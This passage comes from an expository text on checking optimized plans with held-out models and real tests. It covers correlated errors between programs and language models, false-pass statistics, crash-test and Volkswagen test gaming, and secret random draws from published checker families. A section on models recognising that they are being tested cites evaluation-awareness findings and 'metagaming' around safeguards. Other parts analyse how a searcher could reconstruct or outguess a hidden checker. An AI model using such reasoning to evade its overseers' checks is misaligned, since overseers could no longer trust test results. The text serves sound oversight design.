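*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

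The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many.

A checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to how well it will catch another program's errors. Many pairs of programs never failed on the same case, but one California program failed on all 323 cases that one Virginia program failed on, despite failing on less than 0.1% of cases overall. As a checker for the Virginia program, it would have been wrong every time it was needed. Comparing their outputs could still have revealed a problem, because a failure meant an error in any of 241 outputs and the two programs might have given different wrong answers.

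The shared faults came mostly from the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these shared faults. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

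These were short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They point out that hardware engineers work out how several parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different. The builder of a checker could similarly list the search model's assumptions and choose a checker that does not share them.

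### Language models that make the same mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and that people have begun experimenting with the idea again. But the versions are only as independent as the language models that wrote them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

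On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to this agreement and a shared architecture about 8, so most of the agreement remained even between models with neither in common. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of this, since good models should agree when the official answer is wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A checker from another company may therefore still share the search model's errors.

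The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the ρ in the formula above. Suppose a checker approves only the answers that match its own, and it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the checker will approve 30% of the first model's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure is

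κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Different wrong answers count as disagreement. Among 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. They conclude that using a held-out model as the judge is not enough.

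Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these two studies, and neither study tested a search that optimizes against a model. The trend is still a reason for caution, because if the best models are also the most alike, the most accurate checker available may give less protection than a slightly weaker one with different errors.

### Estimating δ

The correlation calculation shows why shared errors matter, but an operator doesn't need to know ρ. The operator can instead collect bad plans that fooled the search model and count how many the checker passes, because that count already includes the effect of shared errors.

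The test plans have to come from searches like the one whose plans the checker will judge. Random bad plans would be a poor test, for the same reason that random games were a poor test of Aguilar Martín's world models. The operator should run the real search method for at least as long as the searcher will, on problems whose outcomes someone can establish, and keep the final plans that turn out to be bad. Some searches should continue after the checker rejects a plan, because a searcher's tenth plan may differ in kind from its first.

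Even if the checker rejects every one of these plans, δ might not be zero. If δ is the true rate, the chance of no false passes in n independent bad plans is (1 − δ)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when δ is about 3/n, so an operator who sees no false passes can say with 95% confidence that δ is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show that δ is at most 10⁻⁴, the operator needs about 30,000 bad plans without a single false pass. If some pass, the number rises:

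| False passes found | Bad plans needed to show δ ≤ 1% | Bad plans needed to show δ ≤ 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 63,000 |

On Tian and colleagues' Wall task, 61% of the final plans failed, so producing 30,000 bad plans would take about 49,000 searches. That is feasible in a simulator but rarely feasible if each outcome requires a laboratory measurement.

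Bad plans of the kind needed for a test can be scarce even when bad plans in general are plentiful, as in the protein data. The large collection has 478,391 non-binders, which came from an older, energy-based method. A filter that rejected all of them would have a δ of at most about six in a million, but only for designs like those. The RFdiffusion set has 432 non-binders, so even rejecting all of them could not show that a filter's δ is below about 0.7%.

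The rule also requires the plans to be independent. If 30,000 bad plans come from 50 searches, and the plans from each search all exploit the same error, they count as 50 independent plans. The operator can then claim only that δ is below about 6%. Plans from one type of problem also give little evidence about other types.

The operator should fix the number of test plans and the checker's pass mark before starting. If the operator makes the checker stricter after a false pass, the stricter version needs a new set of test plans. The operator must not reveal to the searcher which test plans passed, since it could reuse any of them to get past the checker.

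An operator who can't collect 30,000 suitable bad plans has to use the δ that the evidence supports. With 300 bad plans and no false passes, that δ is 1%. If the people in charge accept a total risk of 1%, the budget is one submission.

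## Using a real test as the checker

Sometimes the operator can try the plan itself instead of asking another model about it. For example, someone can drive across a bridge to see whether it holds. The result doesn't depend on a surveyor's mistake or an equation missing from a simulator, or on any data, architecture or physical assumptions that the search model and a second model would share.

A bad plan can still pass a real test. The driver crosses on one dry day, but the bridge may flood in March. If a plan fails only under conditions that occur on one day in 1,000, there is a 97% chance that 30 randomly chosen test days will all miss them. The test may also differ from the plan, as when the driver crosses in a small car and the firm later sends a loaded van. A physical test removes the search model's errors about what will happen, but people still decide what to measure, and they can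 overlook something important. If the firm never thought of weight limits when it bought its map, it probably won't think of them when it briefs the driver.

Real tests also cost money and can do harm. Let b be the chance that a plan is bad, H the harm it does at full scale if it is, and h the harm a bad plan does during the trial. Carrying out the plan untested has an expected harm of bH. Testing first, and stopping if the trial fails, has an expected harm of

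b(h + δH),

where δ is the trial's false acceptance rate. A trial that does 1% of the full harm and passes 10% of bad plans reduces the expected harm to 11% of what it would have been. As h approaches H, the benefit disappears, because running the trial is then nearly the same as carrying out the plan.

### Plans that fit into a small trial

A small trial works well if a failure stays small, appears soon and has the same causes as a failure at full scale. For example, a courier firm can send one van along a new route, a farmer can treat one field, and a software company can release an update to 1% of its users and withdraw it if their machines crash.

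Some failures appear only at full scale. One van may get through a side street in four minutes, but 300 vans would block it. Model bridges have a similar problem, because a beam's weight grows with the cube of its length but its cross-section only with the square. A one-tenth-scale model made of the same material therefore bears only a tenth as much stress from its own weight as the full-size bridge. Engineers can hang extra weights on the model to correct for this, but they calculate those weights from theory, so the check again depends on a theoretical model, though a very well-established one.

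Other failures appear only after the test has ended. A trial of a few months can't reveal corrosion that takes twenty years. Testers can speed up the corrosion, but then they have to assume how the fast version relates to the slow one.

Even one small trial of a plan is unsafe if a failure can grow by itself. Releasing a hundred insects that carry a gene designed to spread through the wild population, or putting a self-copying program on the open internet, could end up carrying out the whole plan. The DNA screening described earlier has the same problem, because making a suspicious sequence to see whether it produces a pathogen creates the danger that the screening was meant to prevent. An operator can test parts of such a plan, for example by studying the insects in sealed cages, but that leaves out the wild ecosystem, where the worst effects would occur. For the parts that can't be tested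 safely, the operator has to rely on held-out models or leave the plan unapproved.

### A laboratory check on Claude's protein designs

Protein binders are close to the ideal case for a real test, because a failed binder in a laboratory dish harms nobody and one order can include hundreds of designs. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a large trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which two of its Claude models designed binders for 16 target proteins without human input into any design decision.

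In each campaign, which lasted 24 or 48 hours, Claude generated candidates with public design programs. It ranked them by a score that combined three structure predictors, ESMFold2, ESMFold2-Fast and Protenix v2. The score depended mostly on the predictors' confidence scores for the fit between binder and target, so it served as the search model. Claude usually optimized its best candidates over further rounds, then delivered 30 ranked designs per target.

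Anthropic ordered the designs without changing them. It shuffled the sequences and did not tell the laboratories which Claude model or campaign each one came from, or how it ranked. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound, and neither saw the other's results. One target clumped during the measurements, so Shanehsazzadeh excluded it. That left 1,320 designs for 15 targets, including 30 that Shanehsazzadeh had picked from one campaign's leftover candidates by a rule fixed in advance.

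Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10–15% as typical for such campaigns, though the rate depends heavily on the target. In this campaign, 72 of 90 designs bound TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, while none of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound.

Claude's ranking was informative. Across the 41 ranked lists from the three main campaigns, 20 of the first-choice designs bound (49%), compared with 28% of all the designs on those lists. But if each first choice had been a plan awaiting approval, the laboratories would have rejected 21 of the 41. Testing the top five designs on each list would have found at least one binder on 27 lists.

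The search model's scores did little to predict which targets would fail. The three least successful targets yielded 4 binders from 210 designs, yet their median scores were between 0.68 and 0.70, close to the 0.72 for two of the successful targets. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that only experiments can show which targets a campaign has succeeded on.

The laboratories made errors too. They agreed on 1,099 of the 1,235 designs that both measured, or 89%. Some disagreements had physical causes. A change in the solution can produce a signal that resembles binding. Also, Twist Bioscience tested one target, RBX1, while it was attached to a partner protein that covers part of its surface, so a design that binds to the covered part could fail at Twist and pass at the other company. Binding also doesn't show that a protein would work as a drug. Shanehsazzadeh calls this the study's main limitation, since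 nobody tested what the designs do to their targets or confirmed their structures by experiment.

### Predictors outside the ranking score

After the campaigns, Shanehsazzadeh scored the designs again with ten structure predictors under uniform settings. Claude's ranking score had used only three of them. Comparing the scores from those three and from the other seven with the laboratory results shows how informative each group still was about designs that the search had already selected.

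The study used a measure called *average precision*. For each binder in a list of designs ranked by score, it is the share of designs up to and including that one that are binders, averaged over all the binders. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the overall share of binders.

| Score used to rank the designs | Average precision over 13 targets |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.31 |
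| The three predictors in Claude's ranking score | 0.52 |
| The seven other predictors | 0.57 |

The seven other predictors separated binders from non-binders slightly better. One likely reason is that Claude had already filtered the designs on its three predictors. Shanehsazzadeh points out that this filtering lowers the 0.52. The effect was much stronger in Liu and colleagues' protein data.

Before the campaigns, the three predictors together scored 0.66 on a public collection of 3,532 older designs, while the best predictor from an earlier study of that collection scored 0.55. This fits the idea that selection removed part of the three predictors' advantage. However, nobody had tested the seven others as a group on that collection, so they might have done better there too.

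The difference of 0.05 is small, and Shanehsazzadeh gives no statistical test of it. Seven predictors may also beat three because averaging over more of them cancels more noise. The seven were not completely held out either, because Claude could use some of them as substitutes, and 135 of the designs came from a version of BindCraft, which optimizes against AlphaFold2. The result is weak evidence that a predictor outside the search keeps more of its predictive value, and it doesn't show that such a predictor could replace laboratory tests.

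The study was not designed to test secrecy. Claude's instructions named both laboratories and explained that they would measure binding, and its reading material included Adaptyv Bio's reports on earlier competitions. Instead, the concealment kept the laboratories from favouring a particular model or a highly ranked design. Claude received no laboratory results during a campaign, so it had no rejections to learn from. A test of secrecy would need a second group of campaigns in which Claude could see measurements and submit again, followed by a new test that neither group had seen.

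### Safety on the side that nobody crashed

If a real test matched real use exactly, optimizing against it would do no harm, because only a good plan could pass. A searcher can exploit only the differences between the test and real use. A test that always takes place under the same known conditions therefore becomes less informative about other conditions once people start designing for it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars in the United States, found a clear case of this. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour with only the outer 25% of its front. In most cars, the impact misses the main structure that absorbs energy. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver but not always a passenger. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 models,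 and nearly three-quarters of these earned the top rating, "good".

In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
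| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. These two cars visibly differed from side to side once the bumper covers were removed. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did substantially worse on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side only, which an inspection would miss.

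Cars are not perfectly symmetrical, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals can stiffen the driver's side. IIHS considers the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V to be within the normal variation between tests. But a second experiment makes the large differences hard to explain in these ways. IIHS ran an older test, which covers 40% of the car's front, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the other side of the car, so makers who sell the same model worldwide have a reason to strengthen both sides for it, but only IIHS ran the small overlap test.

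A good rating on the driver's side was a poor guide to the passenger side because manufacturers had designed their cars for a known test. This was ordinary engineering, not cheating, and IIHS had even encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if that meant improving more models quickly.

IIHS made the passenger-side test official in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*, from Safe Home Alabama, reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round. These were different cars, so the comparison is loose, but manufacturers apparently responded to the new test as they had to the old one. That is good for passengers, and probably worth more than keeping the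 test unannounced. But IIHS would now need another unexpected test to find out how the cars behave in crashes that manufacturers didn't design them for.

### Volkswagen's diesels on the road

The best-known case of a product built to pass a test was discovered almost by accident. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly. It planned to do this by testing diesels sold in the United States, where emissions limits were strict, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), West Virginia University's emissions research centre. The university's team got the job for about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

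Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. The report does not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies two of the cars as Volkswagens. The team measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that the US limited to about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

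| Car | NOx on the five road routes | NOx on the official laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit |
| Third car, from another maker | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | Not tested |

Thompson and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations. They scanned the cars for faults and found none. Their portable equipment measured NOx to within about 10% of the laboratory's instruments. They started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, because NOx controls work poorly when cold. They also cautioned that three cars were too few to draw conclusions about any technology or class of vehicle.

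The results depended heavily on the conditions. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the second Volkswagen averaged six times the emissions limit, but it stayed under the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour. If the team had driven only on flat motorways with cruise control, the road test might have found nothing wrong.

The measurements showed a gap between the laboratory and the road but not its cause. The team submitted its report in May 2014, and according to CAFEE, Volkswagen's engineers made their admission on 3 September 2015, more than fifteen months later. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes software that Volkswagen had installed in nearly half a million US diesels. The software detected an emissions test and turned on controls that did not work in regular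 use. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

### Tests the agency would not describe

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publicly accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. A week later it sent every manufacturer a one-page letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015). The agency warned that it might test any vehicle under conditions "that may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use", in addition to the standard test cycles. It did not specify speeds, routes or temperatures. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that the new tests would include driving on the road.

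Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's transport office, refused to give details of the tests. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," he said, according to Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*. "They don't need to know." Autoblog's *EPA message to automakers* (2015) quotes him as ruling out a description "today – or actually ever".

The EPA kept the individual tests secret but told manufacturers the standard. An honest manufacturer could tell from the letter that it had to build a car whose emission controls work in all normal driving, and it did not need to know which route the agency would choose. A manufacturer that wanted to pass with dirty cars would have had to make them detect every test the agency might run.

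Undisclosed tests can also reject products whose makers did not cheat. The third diesel in the West Virginia study met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much on the mountain road. A limit written for a laboratory cycle does not specify how much a properly designed car may emit on a steep climb. The EPA would have to decide that before testing, or its hidden tests could penalize makers for results under conditions they were never asked to handle.

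The Volkswagen case does not show that secrecy was necessary. The West Virginia team drove on public roads with a method that any manufacturer could have copied. The software failed there because its makers had prepared it for the laboratory. A published road test with enough variety might also have caught it.

### When the system knows it is a test

Measuring a protein doesn't change whether it binds, and the RAV4's structure did not change when IIHS aimed the barrier at it. The Volkswagens' emissions did change during tests, because the software controlling them could respond to signs that a test was under way. Any active system, meaning one that senses its surroundings and chooses what to do, may also behave differently when tested. The test can then be physically real and accurate but show only how the system behaves during tests.

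Let r be the chance that a bad system recognizes the test and behaves well because of it, and let δ₀ be the chance that it would pass otherwise. It then passes with probability

r + (1 − r)δ₀.

With the checker from the earlier Bayes example, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is good by 47.5. If bad systems recognize the test half the time, they pass 51% of the time instead of 2%, and the factor drops to 1.9. At 90% recognition, the factor is 1.05, so a pass is almost no evidence that the system is good.

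Running more tests helps only if the system might recognize some and miss others. Suppose a system misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognize a test, and it recognizes 90% of them. If it recognizes each one independently, it passes 30 tests in a row only about 4% of the time. But if all 30 take place in the same laboratory and share the same telltale sign, it may recognize either all of them or none, in which case it passes the whole series 90% of the time. In the West Virginia study, the first Volkswagen went through the official cycle twice and the second three times, and thirty more runs would not have exposed either car.

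Engineers had to program Volkswagen's software to detect a test, but a language model may infer that it is being tested from details of the task, such as an implausible company or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). This makes good behaviour in the tests weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere, though it does not show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

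Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had reached that conclusion about an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before release. The AI publication Transformer quotes Apollo as writing that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" of either alignment or misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

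Counting such signs is difficult because evaluators mostly find them in a model's written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote about being tested much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transformer notes that the true rate may be higher still because Astra wrote down less of its reasoning than its predecessors. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its assigned task *metagaming*. The company considers this harmless in itself but necessary for getting around safeguards, and warns that it may disappear from the written reasoning as training continues.

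An operator can make a test harder to recognize by building it from real work, or by checking a random sample of what the system does in ordinary use. But the closer a test comes to real use, the more harm a failure can do. The West Virginia team could accept that risk because three cars on a few thousand kilometres of road add very little pollution. A fully realistic test of whether an AI system would black out a power grid has to give the system the ability to do it.

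### What thirty clean trials leave open

Even a test that no system can recognize is limited by the number of trials. By the rule of three, 30 independent trials without a failure still leave a failure rate of about 10% possible. The exact limits are:

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
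| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single crash test can be useful, despite what the first row may suggest. IIHS can rate a car after one crash because engineers have good reason to think that an identical car hitting the same barrier will crumple in much the same way. That knowledge comes from outside the test and covers only repeats of the same crash, so it did not show what would happen on the passenger's side.

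Without such knowledge, a short series of trials is a weak checker. A plan that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure. Carrying it out 1,000 times would then lead to about 50 failures on average. Showing that a plan fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, all under conditions like those the plan will face.

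## Can a checking model play the part of a cryptographic key?

A held-out checker protects people only as long as the searcher does not know what it contains. Cryptographers have distrusted safeguards that rely on secrecy since the nineteenth century, because an opponent may steal, copy or work out whatever the defender is hiding. They make one exception for the *key*, a short, random secret that the users of a publicly known system can replace whenever they like. Whether it is acceptable to rely on a secret checker therefore depends on how closely the checker resembles a key.

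### What Kerckhoffs asked for

The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), separated ciphers for a short exchange of letters between a few people from ciphers that an army's commanders would use for years. Commanders can't change their arrangements at a moment's notice, and the enemy may capture whatever they carry. For them, Kerckhoffs set six requirements:

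1. The system must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.
3. The users must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. The system must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, with no mental strain and no long list of rules.

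Cryptographers now call the second requirement *Kerckhoffs's principle*. By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the physical parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, not the key. If many officers carry a code dictionary, any battle may expose it, even if every officer is loyal. He wanted the French army to replace its dictionary with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

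Kerckhoffs thought changeable keys were essential but did not trust them to make up for a weak cipher. Some experts argued that a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, because wartime orders rarely needed to stay secret for longer, and that a breakable cipher did little harm because officers could change the key at will. Kerckhoffs replied that many messages stay sensitive for more than a day, and he called the changeable key a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in a long campaign. Once the enemy had worked out the key from one message, it could instantly read every other message that used it.

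### The enemy knows the system

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) builds a mathematical theory of ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows the system. The enemy knows every way the system could scramble a message and how likely each is, but not which one the users picked. Shannon considered this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, since "one must expect his system to be found out eventually".

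On this view, the secrecy comes from the keys that the users might have picked but didn't. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse its one transformation. But having many possible keys isn't enough. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of an intercepted English message usually leave only one plausible solution. Every key preserves the patterns of the language, and a codebreaker can use those patterns instead of trying the keys one by one.

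Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which Levchenko (2017) excerpts in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides. Under their principle of *open design*, a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

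A good safeguard can have secrets, though people often shorten these ideas to "no security through obscurity" and conclude that it can't. *Security by Obscurity*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), points out that a defender can almost never do without secrets and must choose carefully which ones to rely on. Keys are better secrets than algorithms because it is easy to use different keys in different places, and because anyone can calculate how hard a random key is to guess.

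Kerckhoffs's second requirement is that a system must stay secure if the enemy gets hold of it, but nobody has to publish it. An operator may hide the design as an extra precaution, as long as the safety argument doesn't depend on the design being hidden.

### Comparing a model with a key

A good key is random, hard to guess, and easy to replace, and it reveals nothing about the key that replaces it. A 128-bit key has all of these properties because a computer can pick it at random from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities in a fraction of a second.

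Suppose an operator has spent two years building one held-out simulator of a power grid from public equipment data and textbook physics. Its builders made the choices that competent engineers tend to make, rather than random ones, and a capable searcher can make the same choices from the same sources.

The searcher's substitute doesn't have to be exact, unlike the key to a well-designed cipher, which produces gibberish if even one bit is wrong. If a third of the bad plans that fool the substitute also fool the real simulator, the first one submitted has a one-in-three chance of passing. The searcher can practise on the substitute as often as it likes without using up a submission. Kim and colleagues' finding that language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer suggests that useful substitutes may be easy to find.

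In Shannon's theory, an enemy who doesn't know which type of cipher the users chose can treat the type as part of the key and give each possibility a probability. A searcher can do the same with checkers. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three well-known simulators that the operator might be using. If those estimates are sound, a bad plan that can pass only the first simulator has a 60% chance of passing the check, and one that can pass the first two has a 90% chance. The operator may believe that δ is one in ten thousand, but has no way to find out what probabilities the searcher has assigned.

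If the simulator leaks, replacing it may take another two years. The same team would probably build the new version from the same data and physics, so the old one would be a good guide to the new one's mistakes. Retraining a learned model from a new random starting point is much quicker, but the new version inherits any fault in the training data.

A single expensive model is therefore more like the army's code dictionary than a key. It can still help an honest engineer, who wants a bridge that stands up and has no reason to build a copy of the test. It will catch many plans that exploited the search model by accident. The weakness matters when the searcher's aim is to pass the check, whether the searcher is a dishonest contractor or an AI system whose training rewarded it for passing.

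### A public family with a secret draw

The operator can meet Kerckhoffs's requirement by building many checkers instead of one. The operator publishes the whole family, together with the pass marks and the procedure, then draws one member at random and keeps only the draw secret. For a family of N checkers, let

δ = the largest number of members that any one bad plan can fool, divided by N.

A bad plan then has at most a δ chance of passing on its first submission, even if the searcher has copies of all the checkers and has run each one a million times. With a public family, δ depends only on the published models and a draw the operator controls, whereas with a single hidden model it depends on what the searcher doesn't know.

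Suppose the family has 16 models and the searcher has four bad plans. Plan A fools models 1 to 4, B fools 5 to 8, C fools 9 to 12 and D fools 13 to 16. If the searcher submits A first, it has a 1/4 chance of passing. If A fails, the operator must have drawn one of the other 12 models, so B has a 1/3 chance. If B also fails, C has a 1/2 chance, and if C fails, D is certain to pass.

A new draw for each submission removes that certainty, but not by much:

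| Submissions | Chance that a bad plan has passed, one fixed draw | Chance that a bad plan has passed, new draw each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 100% | 68% |
| 8 | 100% | 90% |

The fixed draw reaches the sδ limit exactly, because the four plans fool different models. If every bad plan fooled the same four models, a searcher whose first plan failed would gain nothing by submitting another, and the operator could simply remove those models.

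A bad plan that fools all 16 models passes the check no matter which model the operator draws. The courier firm's maps have a shared error of this kind, since all of them omit the weight limits. The secret draw protects only against errors that some of the models don't share.

The draw does not have to give every model in the family an equal chance. If one bad plan fools models 1 and 2 and another fools models 2 and 3, an equal draw among the three lets each plan pass two times in three. If the operator never uses model 2 and tosses a coin between the others, each plan passes only half the time. Shannon compared the assumption that the enemy knows the system to game theory, where each player assumes that the opponent will find out their strategy. An operator who publishes the family and the odds can use game theory to choose odds that minimize the chance of passing for the bad plan most likely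 to pass.

### How large the family has to be

If any bad plan fools even one member, δ is at least 1/N. For a family of 16, δ is therefore at least 6.25% unless no member ever passes a bad plan. A δ of 10⁻⁴ requires at least 10,000 models, and with exactly 10,000, each bad plan can fool at most one.

An operator can easily inflate the number of models. Writing two versions of each of a simulator's 20 components gives 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. But if one version of the bridge component has an error that by itself lets a bad plan through, that plan passes in every simulator containing that version, which is half the family, so δ is 1/2. For δ to fall below 10⁻⁴, every bad plan would have to depend on particular versions of at least 14 components to pass. The letter-replacement cipher had the same weakness, because its many keys all left the same patterns intact.

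An operator also can't establish δ just by looking for bad plans. A search that finds a plan fooling four of the 16 models proves that δ is at least 1/4, but a better search may find one that fools ten. An upper limit requires a proof about all bad plans or a very good understanding of how the models can go wrong. If the operator publishes the family, outsiders can search too, and the operator could pay a reward for any bad plan that fools more members than the published δ allows.

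### When no secret is necessary

If the operator can afford to run every model in the family, a secret draw may be the wrong choice. Suppose that each bad plan fools at most four of the 16 models, and that a good plan passes each model 90% of the time, independently of the others. The operator could draw several models and accept a plan only if it passes all of them:

| Models drawn | Chance that a bad plan passes | Chance that a good plan passes |
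|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 90% |
| 2 | 5% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 66% |
| 5 | 0 | 59% |

Alternatively, the operator could run all 16 models and accept any plan that passes at least 12. About 98% of good plans would pass. To pass, a bad plan would have to fool 12 models instead of four, however many plans the searcher submitted. This rule doesn't rely on a secret, so it needs no limit on resubmissions.

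But the rule fails completely if some bad plan fools 12 models, because the searcher can find that plan in private and be sure it will pass. The same plan would still fail a quarter of the time under a single secret draw, though that is little protection if the plan could do lasting harm.

A secret draw is most useful when each check is too expensive to repeat, as physical tests usually are. Physical tests also make it easier to build a large family, because the operator can draw test conditions instead of models. Suppose an inspector publishes 10,000 road conditions and secretly draws 100 of them for a car. A car that breaks the rules in 5% of the conditions has about a 0.6% chance of passing all 100 tests, and the inspector can quickly make a new draw for the next car. The EPA's undisclosed emissions tests were a looser version of this. Drawing conditions helps less with a simulator, where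 one wrong equation can affect every case.

Even a coin toss could have helped with the crash tests. If IIHS had announced that it would pick which side of the car to test by tossing a coin, a manufacturer that strengthened only the driver's side would have had a 50% chance of being caught on its first model and a 97% chance of being caught at least once over five. The manufacturer would have known everything about the test except the result of the toss, and its best response would have been to make both sides safe.

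### Data structures that survive clever questions

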